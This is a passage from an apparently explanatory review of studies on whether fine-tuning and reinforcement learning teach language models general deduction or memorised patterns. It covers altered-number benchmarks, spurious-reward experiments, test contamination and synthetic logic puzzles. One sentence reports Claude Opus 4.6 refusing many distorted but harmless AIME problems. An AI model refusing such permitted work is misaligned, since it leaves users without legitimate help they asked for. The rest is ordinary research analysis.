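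Supplying more steps as premises had little effect on GSM8K. Llama-3.3-70B's average consistency was 0.798 with one step supplied and 0.791 with five, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 0.855 to 0.892. But the problems are short, and Pandey and colleagues could test at most seven premises. On SynDeduct, some models were much more sensitive. Qwen2.5-Math-72B fell from 0.797 with one supplied step to 0.203 with twelve, which is more than it fell between one hop and twelve (0.567 to 0.258). Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 0.645 to 0.584 as premises were added. So the finding that hops matter more than premises holds for some models but not others.

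### The perfect score on the original problems

Every model had a consistency of 1 at every hop on the original GSM8K problems. Pandey and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the changed problems to memorisation. But the score of 1 is largely a result of selection, because their pipeline keeps a problem only if each model answered the original correctly and the program reproduced the values in its solution.

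A model that solves every version on 90% of attempts would score 100% on the selected originals and 90% on the changed versions, even if it had memorised nothing. Memorisation may explain part of the observed gap, but measuring that part would require testing the model again on the selected originals.

The new numbers also make some problems unrealistic. In one, two vampires arrive in a village of 33 people, and each vampire turns 95 people every night. Qwen2.5-Math-72B applied the growth rule and answered 18,432. GPT-4o, which Pandey and colleagues used to label errors, marked this as faulty logic because the village has too few people. Other variants have weeks of 97 days. A model that does not readily accept such a premise is not necessarily worse at deduction than one that does.

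### The post-training comparisons

To study RL, Pandey and colleagues compared Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models with the mathematical versions, which they treated as having had extra training. To study SFT, they compared two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with the models they took to be the starting points.

| Pair | SynDeduct base | SynDeduct decay | GSM8K base | GSM8K decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
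| **RL, 72B:** Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.687 | 0.060 | 0.915 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 0.567 | 0.027 | 0.916 | 0.173 |
| **RL, 7B:** Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.546 | 0.043 | 0.888 | 0.162 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 0.208 | 0.021 | 0.843 | 0.119 |
| **SFT, 7B:** Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 0.208 | 0.021 | 0.851 | 0.061 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.542 | 0.038 | 0.847 | 0.196 |
| **SFT, 70B:** Llama-3.3-Instruct | 0.847 | 0.021 | 0.853 | 0.201 |
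| R1-Distill-Llama | 0.739 | 0.031 | 0.837 | 0.249 |

Pandey and colleagues interpret the table as showing that RL reduces decay and barely changes the base value on GSM8K, but drastically lowers the base value on the unfamiliar SynDeduct. In their reading, SFT lowers consistency and worsens decay on both datasets, so neither method improves deduction across models and datasets.

The mathematical models provide the best evidence for the pattern account. SynDeduct requires only adding and subtracting small numbers, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets only 21% of the one-hop values right, compared with 55% for the general model. The two models score about the same on familiar word problems. A model that had learned general deduction should not do so much worse when arbitrary names replace familiar things such as books and trains.

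However, the summary's claim about SFT does not match the table. On SynDeduct, the distilled 7B model has a base of 0.542, compared with 0.208 for the comparison model, and it scores higher at every hop from one to twelve. On GSM8K, their bases differ by 0.004, far less than the standard error of either score.

### What else differs between the models

The Qwen pairs differ in much more than RL. According to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba built the mathematical models by continuing to pretrain the general Qwen2.5 base models on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text. It then fine-tuned them on about 2.5 million worked solutions, as well as solutions that call a Python interpreter, and finally applied GRPO to 66,000 problems. The GRPO reward combined a check of the answer with the score of a separate reward model. The general Instruct models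 branch off before the mathematical pretraining and have their own post-training, so a difference between the two models in a pair could come from any of these stages.

The mathematical models may keep performing well on GSM8K because their SFT data, according to the same report, included the GSM8K training problems and synthetic problems derived from them. GSM8K problems with changed numbers therefore closely resemble the training data, while SynDeduct problems are very different from it.

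Context length is another possible cause of the poor SynDeduct scores. Alibaba trained the mathematical models on texts of at most about 4,000 tokens. A SynDeduct prompt contains instructions, an example, some sixty statements and up to twelve supplied steps, and the model's own solution adds to that length. Pandey and colleagues mention token limits as a possible reason for worse results on long inputs. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's scores fit this explanation. It scores far higher than the general 72B model with one supplied step (0.797 against 0.367), but lower from nine steps onward. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) describes models that find the right strategy and then run out of tokens, which ordinary scoring also counts as wrong.

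The 7B distillation pair compares two models post-trained separately from the same base model, rather than one model before and after distillation. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model as it was before Alibaba's SFT and RL. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had SFT on R1's output but no RL, did much better on SynDeduct than the other model, which had Alibaba's SFT followed by RL.

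Even this comparison doesn't favour SFT as a method, because the training texts were so different. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek made the distilled Qwen models by fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples and did not run RL on them directly. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks these down by subject: 395,285 samples of mathematics, 211,129 of code, 177,812 of general tasks, and only about 10,000 each of science and logic. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, more than Alibaba's limit allowed. Hugging Face extended this base model's context to 32,000 tokens before distilling into it to make *OpenR1 Distill 7B*. If DeepSeek also extended the context, the distilled model's advantage on SynDeduct could come partly from being better at reading long prompts.

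The Llama pair is closer to a before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek did start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The distilled model does worse at one hop on SynDeduct, 0.739 against 0.847, but the testing procedure may have contributed to the drop. DeepSeek advises users of R1 models, including those running benchmarks, to avoid a system prompt (a block of general instructions before the user's question). According to NVIDIA, a later R1 release added support for system prompts and no longer has to be forced into its thinking mode. DeduCE uses a system prompt and starts the answer with short finished steps, which may keep a distilled model from producing the long deliberation it learned to write, though nobody has measured how much this affects its score.

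### Problems with the decay numbers

The table uses different scales for decay on GSM8K and SynDeduct. The GSM8K figures give the fall over the whole normalised range, as in the formula, while the SynDeduct figures give roughly the fall per hop. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct therefore has a decay of 0.234 on GSM8K, where its score fell from 0.915 to 0.729 over five hops, but only 0.060 on SynDeduct, where its score fell from 0.687 to 0.042 over twelve hops. The decays can be compared between models on the same dataset, but not between datasets.

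A low starting score also limits how much a model can decay. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 0.208 on SynDeduct and reaches zero at twelve hops. It could not lose more than 0.019 per hop on average, so its small decay is not evidence that it handles longer deductions well. The share of the one-hop score that remains at six hops is more informative: 29% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 45% for the general 7B model and 42% for the distilled one. By this measure, the mathematical model decays fastest of the three, the opposite of what the decay column suggests.

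At 72B, the mathematical model's score falls proportionally less than the general model's as the number of hops increases. At six hops, it keeps 60% of its one-hop score, while the general model keeps 38%. It overtakes the general model at five hops, and at twelve it scores 0.258 against 0.042. A reader who looked only at the base value would conclude that mathematical training damaged the larger model's deduction on SynDeduct, even though it did better on the longer, harder chains.

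For the Llama pair, the paper reports a decay of 0.021 for the original model and 0.031 for the distilled one, which suggests that distillation made the decline steeper. A straight-line fit to the hop-by-hop scores in the paper's appendix gives 0.026 and 0.027, almost no difference. Without the twelfth hop, which has only 120 questions, the fit gives 0.030 for the original and 0.020 for the distilled model, so the estimated effect of SFT on decay depends on whether that one point is included.

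The GSM8K figures are unstable for a different reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a decay of 0.119 in the RL comparison but 0.061 in the SFT comparison. Pandey and colleagues keep only the questions that pass the checks for every model in a comparison, so the set of questions depends on which models are compared. Changing the questions alone moved the decay by 0.058, more than the 0.043 gap between the two 7B models in the RL comparison. Although both models in a pair are tested on the same questions, another set might have given a different gap.

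### Arithmetic or deduction

Many of the errors on GSM8K were in arithmetic. For problems on which a model got every changed version wrong, GPT-4o found 0.75 to 0.88 calculation errors per response, depending on the model, and 0.26 to 0.43 logical errors. Misunderstandings of the question were also common. For example, in a problem where James writes to 71 friends 32 times a week, Phi-4 left out the 32. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o also found many errors in responses to problems that the model had solved in every version. Still, random numbers make the multiplications harder, and a model that multiplies badly will score badly on DeduCE however well it reasons.

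SynDeduct largely removes this difficulty, but models can still fail in other ways. In the one SynDeduct response that the paper prints in full, the model gets the early values right, then repeats "The value of Nalca = 10" dozens of times. It also writes down values for Rondeau and Septembr, which belong to the example in the instructions. It eventually derives the correct answer, −32, but ends by giving −3, so it would be hard to call this a failure of deduction.

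Pandey and colleagues partly address this problem in a later abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They add ProntoQA, a test of chained statements about categories that involves no arithmetic, and again find that the number of hops matters and the number of premises doesn't. They report that fine-tuning and tool use reduce some kinds of error but don't eliminate the decay. If the tools did the arithmetic, something else must contribute to the decay, though it could just be small errors of any kind adding up. The abstract does not repeat the claim that post-training strengthens task-specific patterns.

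### What a controlled version would need

DeduCE shows that models which solve a set of grade-school problems make more mistakes when the same problems have new numbers, and that these mistakes build up over the steps of a solution. It also shows that a model can still do poorly on very simple sums in an unfamiliar format after heavy mathematical training. The comparisons can't show that SFT or RL caused these errors, or that the models learned only patterns.

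To test that claim, an experimenter would train one copy of a base model with SFT and another with RL on the same problems, then measure both alongside the base model. Each model would need enough context for the prompts and a format that suits its training. The experimenter would have to use the same questions in every comparison and select them without regard to whether the tested models had solved the original versions.

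The scoring would also have to separate new mistakes from those carried over from earlier steps. In the problem about Max's trains, the last addition would count as correct because it follows from the value the model had. With a calculator for the arithmetic, the experimenter could measure how often a model takes a valid next step after one, five or twelve earlier steps. If training raised this rate as much on SynDeduct as on GSM8K, and the rate stayed the same as the chain got longer, the model would have learned something more general than the patterns of its training problems.

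## Do the gains survive when a problem's wording or numbers change?

If post-training teaches patterns tied to particular problems, its gains should shrink when those problems change. This became worth checking in 2025, when researchers found that some models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards carried no information about which answers were right, and that some of the same models could reproduce the test problems from memory.

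### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base version of Alibaba's small mathematical model, with GRPO and varied only the reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known answer | 29.1 |
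| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model family. The general Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of these rewards, but Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model's pretraining data, correct rewards clearly helped most, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

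Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code in its solutions more often, although nothing runs the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share with code was around 90% or higher. However, this shift can't explain the whole gain. If responses with and without code had each kept their accuracy, going from 65% to 90% code would have raised the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, about 8 of the 21 points gained.

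It is also puzzling that random rewards change a model in a consistent direction, since good and bad attempts are equally likely to earn them. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Once it has fallen by more than that fraction, only upward pushes apply. A token with a probability of 0.5 is therefore pulled back whenever it leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only pull it upward. On this explanation, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

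### Test problems the models had already seen

Qwen may usually answer MATH-500 problems from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first part of each problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

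Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model also completed 42% of the problems from AMC, an easier competition that leads to the AIME, and 20% of those from the 2024 AIME. It completed none from the 2025 AIME or the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench. So random rewards helped most on problems that were probably in the model's training data.

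Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards could still help a strong mathematical model on problems it had never seen. They generated new arithmetic expressions from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five operations and, in separate runs, on 700 with ten. Correct rewards steadily raised its score past its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer expressions, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

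Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from spurious rewards come from contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included test problems. The arithmetic experiment leaves some doubt. Its answers run to many decimal places, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, which provided much more information than marking each answer right or wrong. Long decimal arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways besides novelty. A habit such as setting out a proof clearly might help with competition problems but not with arithmetic.

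Part of the gain came from overcoming an unfamiliar prompt format rather than from better mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations that the base models had not learned. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent progress during RL only brought it up to the score it gets without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar complaint about several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official and standardised results for the same models.

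### Replies and rival explanations

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with wrong rewards, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers then copied internal signals from the trained Qwen model into the original, layer by layer, and found that the answer seems to be retrieved around layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons there raised or lowered the score on contaminated tests.

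Yan and colleagues have good evidence that retrieval happens, but they may overstate how often. They treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, including questions from the MinervaMath set. Wu and colleagues had found that, given the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, the same model could complete only one of the 272. The model may therefore have solved some of the questions that Yan and colleagues counted as remembered.

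Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as explanations for the gains from random rewards. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they switched it off. Random rewards also helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, it went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. The Llama result is limited evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1. Stronger evidence comes from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated but did not make similar gains, so contamination alone is evidently not enough to produce them.

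Their explanation is that a strong model produces few wrong attempts, so random rewards reinforce fewer errors and do less damage. But their formula implies that random rewards, on average, remove exactly the advantage that correct rewards would have given to the right attempts. With 14 right attempts out of 16, that advantage, and therefore the expected loss, is 14 × 2/16 = 1.75 before scaling. This may explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but it doesn't explain why accuracy goes up.

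*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that something other than stored answers is involved. It tested saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in pretraining on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. One copy came from the end of the main phase of pretraining, and another from slightly later, after the developers had switched to carefully chosen, task-focused text. Both learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later copy had produced the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had produced them, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy 0.6.

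In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained the model with random rewards. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, provided that the prompt still told the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The prompts contained no problems to learn from, so training must have made the model more reliable at something it could already do, perhaps just writing out the steps and the answer in the expected form. The average gains show the size of the effect better than the best runs do, because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

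*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, leaves the question open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. Under all the proposed explanations, though, random rewards bring out something the model had already learned in pretraining. A higher score on a fixed test is therefore poor evidence of new deductive skill, at least for Qwen models, unless a control run with random rewards fails to produce the same gain. Changing the test problems is another way to check how much of a gain depends on remembered answers.

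### New numbers in competition problems

For the VAR-MATH test, Yao and colleagues gave competition problems up to five sets of numbers each. They wrote variants for 37 of the 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, 24 of the 30 from the 2024 AIME, and 25 of the 30 from the 2025 AIME. In a typical template, two cyclists ride towards each other between cities 45 miles apart, and their speeds change from one variant to the next.

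Light-R1-7B scored 78.6% on the original AMC problems and 75.8% on the loose measure, which averages over all variants. It scored 54.9% on the strict measure, which requires a correct answer to every variant. Yao and colleagues take drops like the one from the original to the strict score as evidence that RL methods rely on superficial heuristics, but the loose score was barely below the original. The last column of the table shows the strict score that each loose score would produce if a model were equally likely to solve every variant and its errors were independent.

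| Model | Original | Loose | Strict | Strict with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (untrained) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Eurus-2-7B | 58.3 | 49.9 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4 | 52.2 | 33.6 | 3.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 4.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 19.3 |
| Light-R1-7B | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (untrained) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
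| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 22.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 46.2 |

Light-R1-7B's 54.9% is more than twice the 25% expected if its right answers were spread randomly across problems at its average accuracy. Its right answers cluster on particular problems, which would be expected if it could reliably solve those problems even when the numbers change.

The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell far more, from 36.9% to 2.0%. The paper's headline figures obscure this contrast. It reports average declines for RL-trained 7B models of 47.9% on the AMC, 58.8% on the 2024 AIME and 72.9% on the 2025 AIME, but those averages match its own results only if the untrained model is counted among the trained ones. Without it, the declines are 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%.

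Comparing the trained and untrained models on the variants is a more useful test of whether the gains survive. On the original AMC problems, the five trained 7B models scored 21 to 42 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the variants, their loose scores were 27 to 53 points higher, and each model's lead was larger than on the originals. But among the 32B models, DAPO's lead stayed at about 58 points and SRPO's shrank from 53 to 47.

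On the AIME, the trained models kept their leads over their untrained counterparts in most cases. The clearest exception is Oat-Zero-7B, whose lead on the 2024 problems shrank from 23 points to 14. Its loose score was 34% below its original score, compared with a 27% drop for the untrained model. Memorised answers could explain the difference, but so could chance, since the set has only 30 problems. SRPO's score also fell more than its untrained counterpart's on the 2024 AIME, by 16% compared with 10%.

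The untrained model lost 14 points on the AMC when the numbers changed, which fits the finding that it had probably seen many of these problems. If RL had mainly taught it to retrieve stored answers, the trained models should have lost at least as many points, but they lost between 2 and 11. Whatever the effect of random rewards, RL recipes like those used in practice seem to have made these models less dependent on the original numbers.

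The comparison has limits. The developers of these models used different data and methods, and Light-R1's published recipe combines SFT, preference training and RL, so its results can't be credited to RL alone. The untrained models may also lose points by presenting answers badly. New numbers are a mild change, since a model can still solve the problem with a memorized formula.

### Paraphrases, new numbers and translations together

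Li and colleagues tested more kinds of change. They took 100 problems (60 from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and 40 from the 2023 AMC) and, for each one, made three paraphrases, three renumbered versions with new answers, and five translations. Each model made 48 attempts at the original and 16 at each variant, for a total of 224 attempts per problem.

They also did their own SFT, so the same model can be compared before and after this stage. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 45,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B-Base on 90,000. DeepSeekMath-7B has a context window of only about 4,000 tokens, so they trained it on a mixture with shorter solutions. They then compared these models with the finished versions released by Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba made its finished models by distillation, first on fixed solutions from larger Qwen3 models and then on-policy. Only DeepSeek's finished model had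 gone through RL, using GRPO.

| Model | At least one paraphrase solved | All three solved | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 224 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: base | 53% | 26% | 2.5% | 47% |
| After SFT | 75% | 58% | 22.7% | 77% |
| Released model | 89% | 84% | 55.6% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B: base | 55% | 33% | 2.9% | 55% |
| After SFT | 81% | 65% | 28.6% | 83% |
| Released model | 90% | 87% | 57.2% | 90% |
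| DeepSeekMath-7B: base | 22% | 5% | 0.0% | 15% |
| After SFT | 46% | 21% | 1.1% | 45% |
| Released model (GRPO) | 45% | 20% | 1.0% | 37% |

SFT raised the share of problems for which Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases from 26% to 58%, and the released model reached 84%. Most of this gain probably comes from higher accuracy rather than less sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues split the 48 attempts at each *unchanged* problem into three batches of 16 and scored the batches as though they were paraphrases. The share of problems solved in all three batches rose with training in the same way.

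Their other results support this reading. Given 48 attempts at the original wording, Qwen3-4B solved 49% of the problems before training, 76% after SFT and 90% in the released version. With the 48 attempts spread over three paraphrases, it solved 53%, 75% and 89%. If the base model had depended on a particular wording, it should have solved many more problems with three wordings than with one, but the paraphrases made little difference at any stage. The base model's problem was a low success rate, which training raised substantially.

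Translating the problems is a harder test of whether a model learned patterns tied to wording, since nearly all the SFT solutions were in English. With 16 attempts per problem, SFT raised Qwen3-4B's success from 37% to 69% in English and from 15% to 47% in Swahili, a gain of 32 points in both. Qwen3-8B went from 23% to 72% in Icelandic. Across eight other languages and three models, SFT always helped, by 4 to 49 points. A model that had only learned common solution phrases in English wouldn't improve this much. However, training did not close the gap between languages. The released Qwen3-4B solved 88% of the problems in English and 53% in Swahili, which suggests weaknesses remaining from pretraining.

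The results for RL are less encouraging. DeepSeek's GRPO model solved all three paraphrases for 20% of the problems, against 21% for the model that Li and colleagues had trained with SFT. On the renumbered problems it was 3 points ahead. In 48 attempts per problem, it gave 10 different answers, compared with 29 for the SFT model, but it didn't settle on one answer more often. This comparison doesn't isolate RL's effect, because DeepSeek applied GRPO to its own SFT model rather than theirs. The two models were trained separately from the same base model and ended up about equally consistent. Both solved only about 1% of the AIME problems per attempt, and RL may do more for stronger models.

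With many attempts, the trained models solved AIME problems that the base models didn't. Within 224 attempts, Qwen3-4B solved 47% of the problems before training, 77% after SFT and 90% in the released version. This is evidence against the idea that SFT only makes existing solutions more frequent, but it's not conclusive. The base model's figure was still rising, from 43% at 144 attempts to 47% at 224, and it might have solved more problems with further attempts. For DeepSeekMath, the GRPO model solved 37% and the SFT model 45%, a difference of five problems out of 60 that Li and colleagues found could be due to chance. Nearly every model eventually solved nearly all the AMC problems, so those results reveal little about whether training lets a model solve new problems. On a single attempt at the AMC problems, however, the GRPO model did clearly better, scoring 22.8% against the SFT model's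 17.0%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether standard methods can detect that a model has memorised its fine-tuning problems. They trained each base model on just 200 problems for up to 20 passes, then used the methods to tell those problems from 200 unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.51 and 0.65. Because they barely detected even deliberate memorisation, a clean result for a released model is weak evidence that it hasn't memorised the test problems, which is a good reason to test models on changed problems instead.

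### Whether strong models still fail

The large models in VAR-MATH lost little accuracy when the numbers changed. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved every original AMC problem and 99.2% of the variants. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93.4% to 87.0% on the 2025 AIME. Its strict score, which counts a problem only if the model solves every variant, was 76.7%, well above the 50% expected if its errors were independent.

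Rewording can still cause errors in capable models, as the FormInv results for Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. Thomas and Thomas also found that different models have trouble with different rewordings. Swapping the two sides of a comparison, so that "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x", led Claude Sonnet to a wrong answer in 16.7% of cases and GPT-4o in none. When a definition replaced a technical term, GPT-4o failed in 10% of cases and Claude in 6% to 8%. The order of a comparison probably wouldn't affect a model that used general deduction, since the two statements mean the same thing.

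On 100 harder theorems, failure rates were between 28% and 35% for every kind of rewording. The two models trained for long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent. This suggests that such training makes models less sensitive to wording on harder problems, but the nine models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) went much further, distorting the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as writing words backwards, inserting "not not" before adjectives, mixing two problems together word by word, or laying the text out in a zigzag grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt always explained how to undo the distortion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the distorted prompts, which lowered its score, but we can't infer anything about its reasoning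 from those refusals. The five open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse. Averaged across the distortions, their accuracy fell by up to 54%, and on some distortions it fell by up to 100%.

These drops reflect more than sensitivity to wording. Models read text in tokens rather than letters, so unscrambling a grid is itself difficult, and responses that ran out of space counted as wrong. Golikov and colleagues therefore also asked models to solve several unrelated, undistorted problems in one response and scored only the last one. The open-weight models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The last problem hadn't changed, so the decline came from the models' own earlier writing. A model that has to unscramble a problem also writes a lot before it starts on the mathematics.

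## Does training on logic problems teach rules of inference?

It is hard to tell from competition mathematics whether a model has learned rules of inference, because solving a problem also takes mathematical knowledge and the model may have seen the problem before. In an artificial logic problem, the experimenter writes every premise, a program works out exactly what follows, and the arbitrary words give the model little to recall. Researchers have trained models on such problems and then tested them on longer proofs, puzzles of other sizes, or problems generated in a different way. The results vary widely. Some models solved no problems longer than those they had trained on, while another solved 87% of problems with more than twice as many steps as any in its training.

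### A model that could have learned the rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on logic problems. BERT is a 2018 Google model that classifies text instead of writing it. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is happy") and rules with one to three conditions. The rules are random, so being happy may imply being complicated. The model answers true if the facts and rules imply that another adjective applies to Alice, and false if they don't. Solving a problem takes up to six steps.

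One correct method, forward chaining, marks the given facts as true, then marks the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are already marked, and repeats the second step until nothing changes. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are "B gives E", "B and C give F" and "A and B give D". One pass marks E and F but not D, because nothing establishes A.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can carry out this method. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer performs one pass. A network with n layers can then handle n − 2 steps, so the standard twelve-layer BERT can handle ten. The hand-built version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so a lack of capacity can't explain why an ordinarily trained BERT fails on such problems.

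The ordinary training problems came from two methods. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and computes what follows. The "answers first" method randomly labels each adjective true or false, then picks facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce any problem of this kind, and a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on problems from both.

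| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

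Random guessing would give 50%. Training on both kinds of problem fixed the failure on those two kinds, but the failure returned after a slight change to the generator.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that predict the answer without any reasoning. One such feature is the number of rules. An extra rule can add conclusions but never removes any, so a problem with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true". Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Combinations of features predict the answer even better. With 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% of the answers were "true". These relationships change with the way the problems are generated, so a model that relies on them makes errors on problems generated differently.

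To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the rules-first training set so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 rules. Training on the new set raised BERT's accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The BERT trained on the original set also did worse on the rebalanced problems than on the ordinary ones (88.3% against 95.5% at six steps), which confirms that it had been using the number of rules. Rebalancing this one feature took 5.6 million generated problems, and the number needed grows quickly as more features are removed together.

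Even so, most of the gap remained after rebalancing, and BERT probably did more than count. The version trained on rules-first problems still solved 96% of the three-step answers-first problems, which would be hard using only crude statistics. It may have learned a rough form of chaining that fails on deeper problems. BERT also has to answer in a single pass through its layers. A model that generates text can write down each conclusion and use it in the next step, so BERT's failure doesn't establish what such a model can learn.

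### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

Xie and colleagues' knights-and-knaves puzzles are harder, because a solver has to try out assumptions as well as follow rules. Before fine-tuning, the best ordinary models solved at most 11% of the eight-person puzzles, though OpenAI's o1 solved 86%. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on one puzzle size at a time, from two to eight people, usually with 1,000 puzzles. Some runs used worked solutions and others only the answers.

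The fine-tuned models memorised heavily. LiMem measures the share of puzzles that a model solves but then fails when the puzzle is changed, and it reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. Changing a statement hurt performance more than changing the names or the order of the text. When knights were redefined as liars, the models failed almost completely, and Llama's LiMem was about 80%.

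The trained models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on all other sizes, with the largest gains on puzzles of up to six people. In the most striking run, GPT-4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from almost none to 52%. Random guessing would solve only 1 in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, too many for stored answers to explain the result.

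Memorisation and generalisation can grow together because both reduce the SFT loss. A model may learn a method that works on some puzzles, then lower its loss further by storing the answers to the rest. Suppose it recalls the answer to every training puzzle, and its method solves half of all new puzzles. Changed versions of the training puzzles are new to it, so it solves half of those too. The consistency ratio is then 0.5, and LiMem is 1 × (1 − 0.5), or 50%. A model can therefore have a high LiMem on the training puzzles and still have a fairly general method. LiMem and the consistency ratio may have risen together during fine-tuning because the models stored more answers while their method improved.

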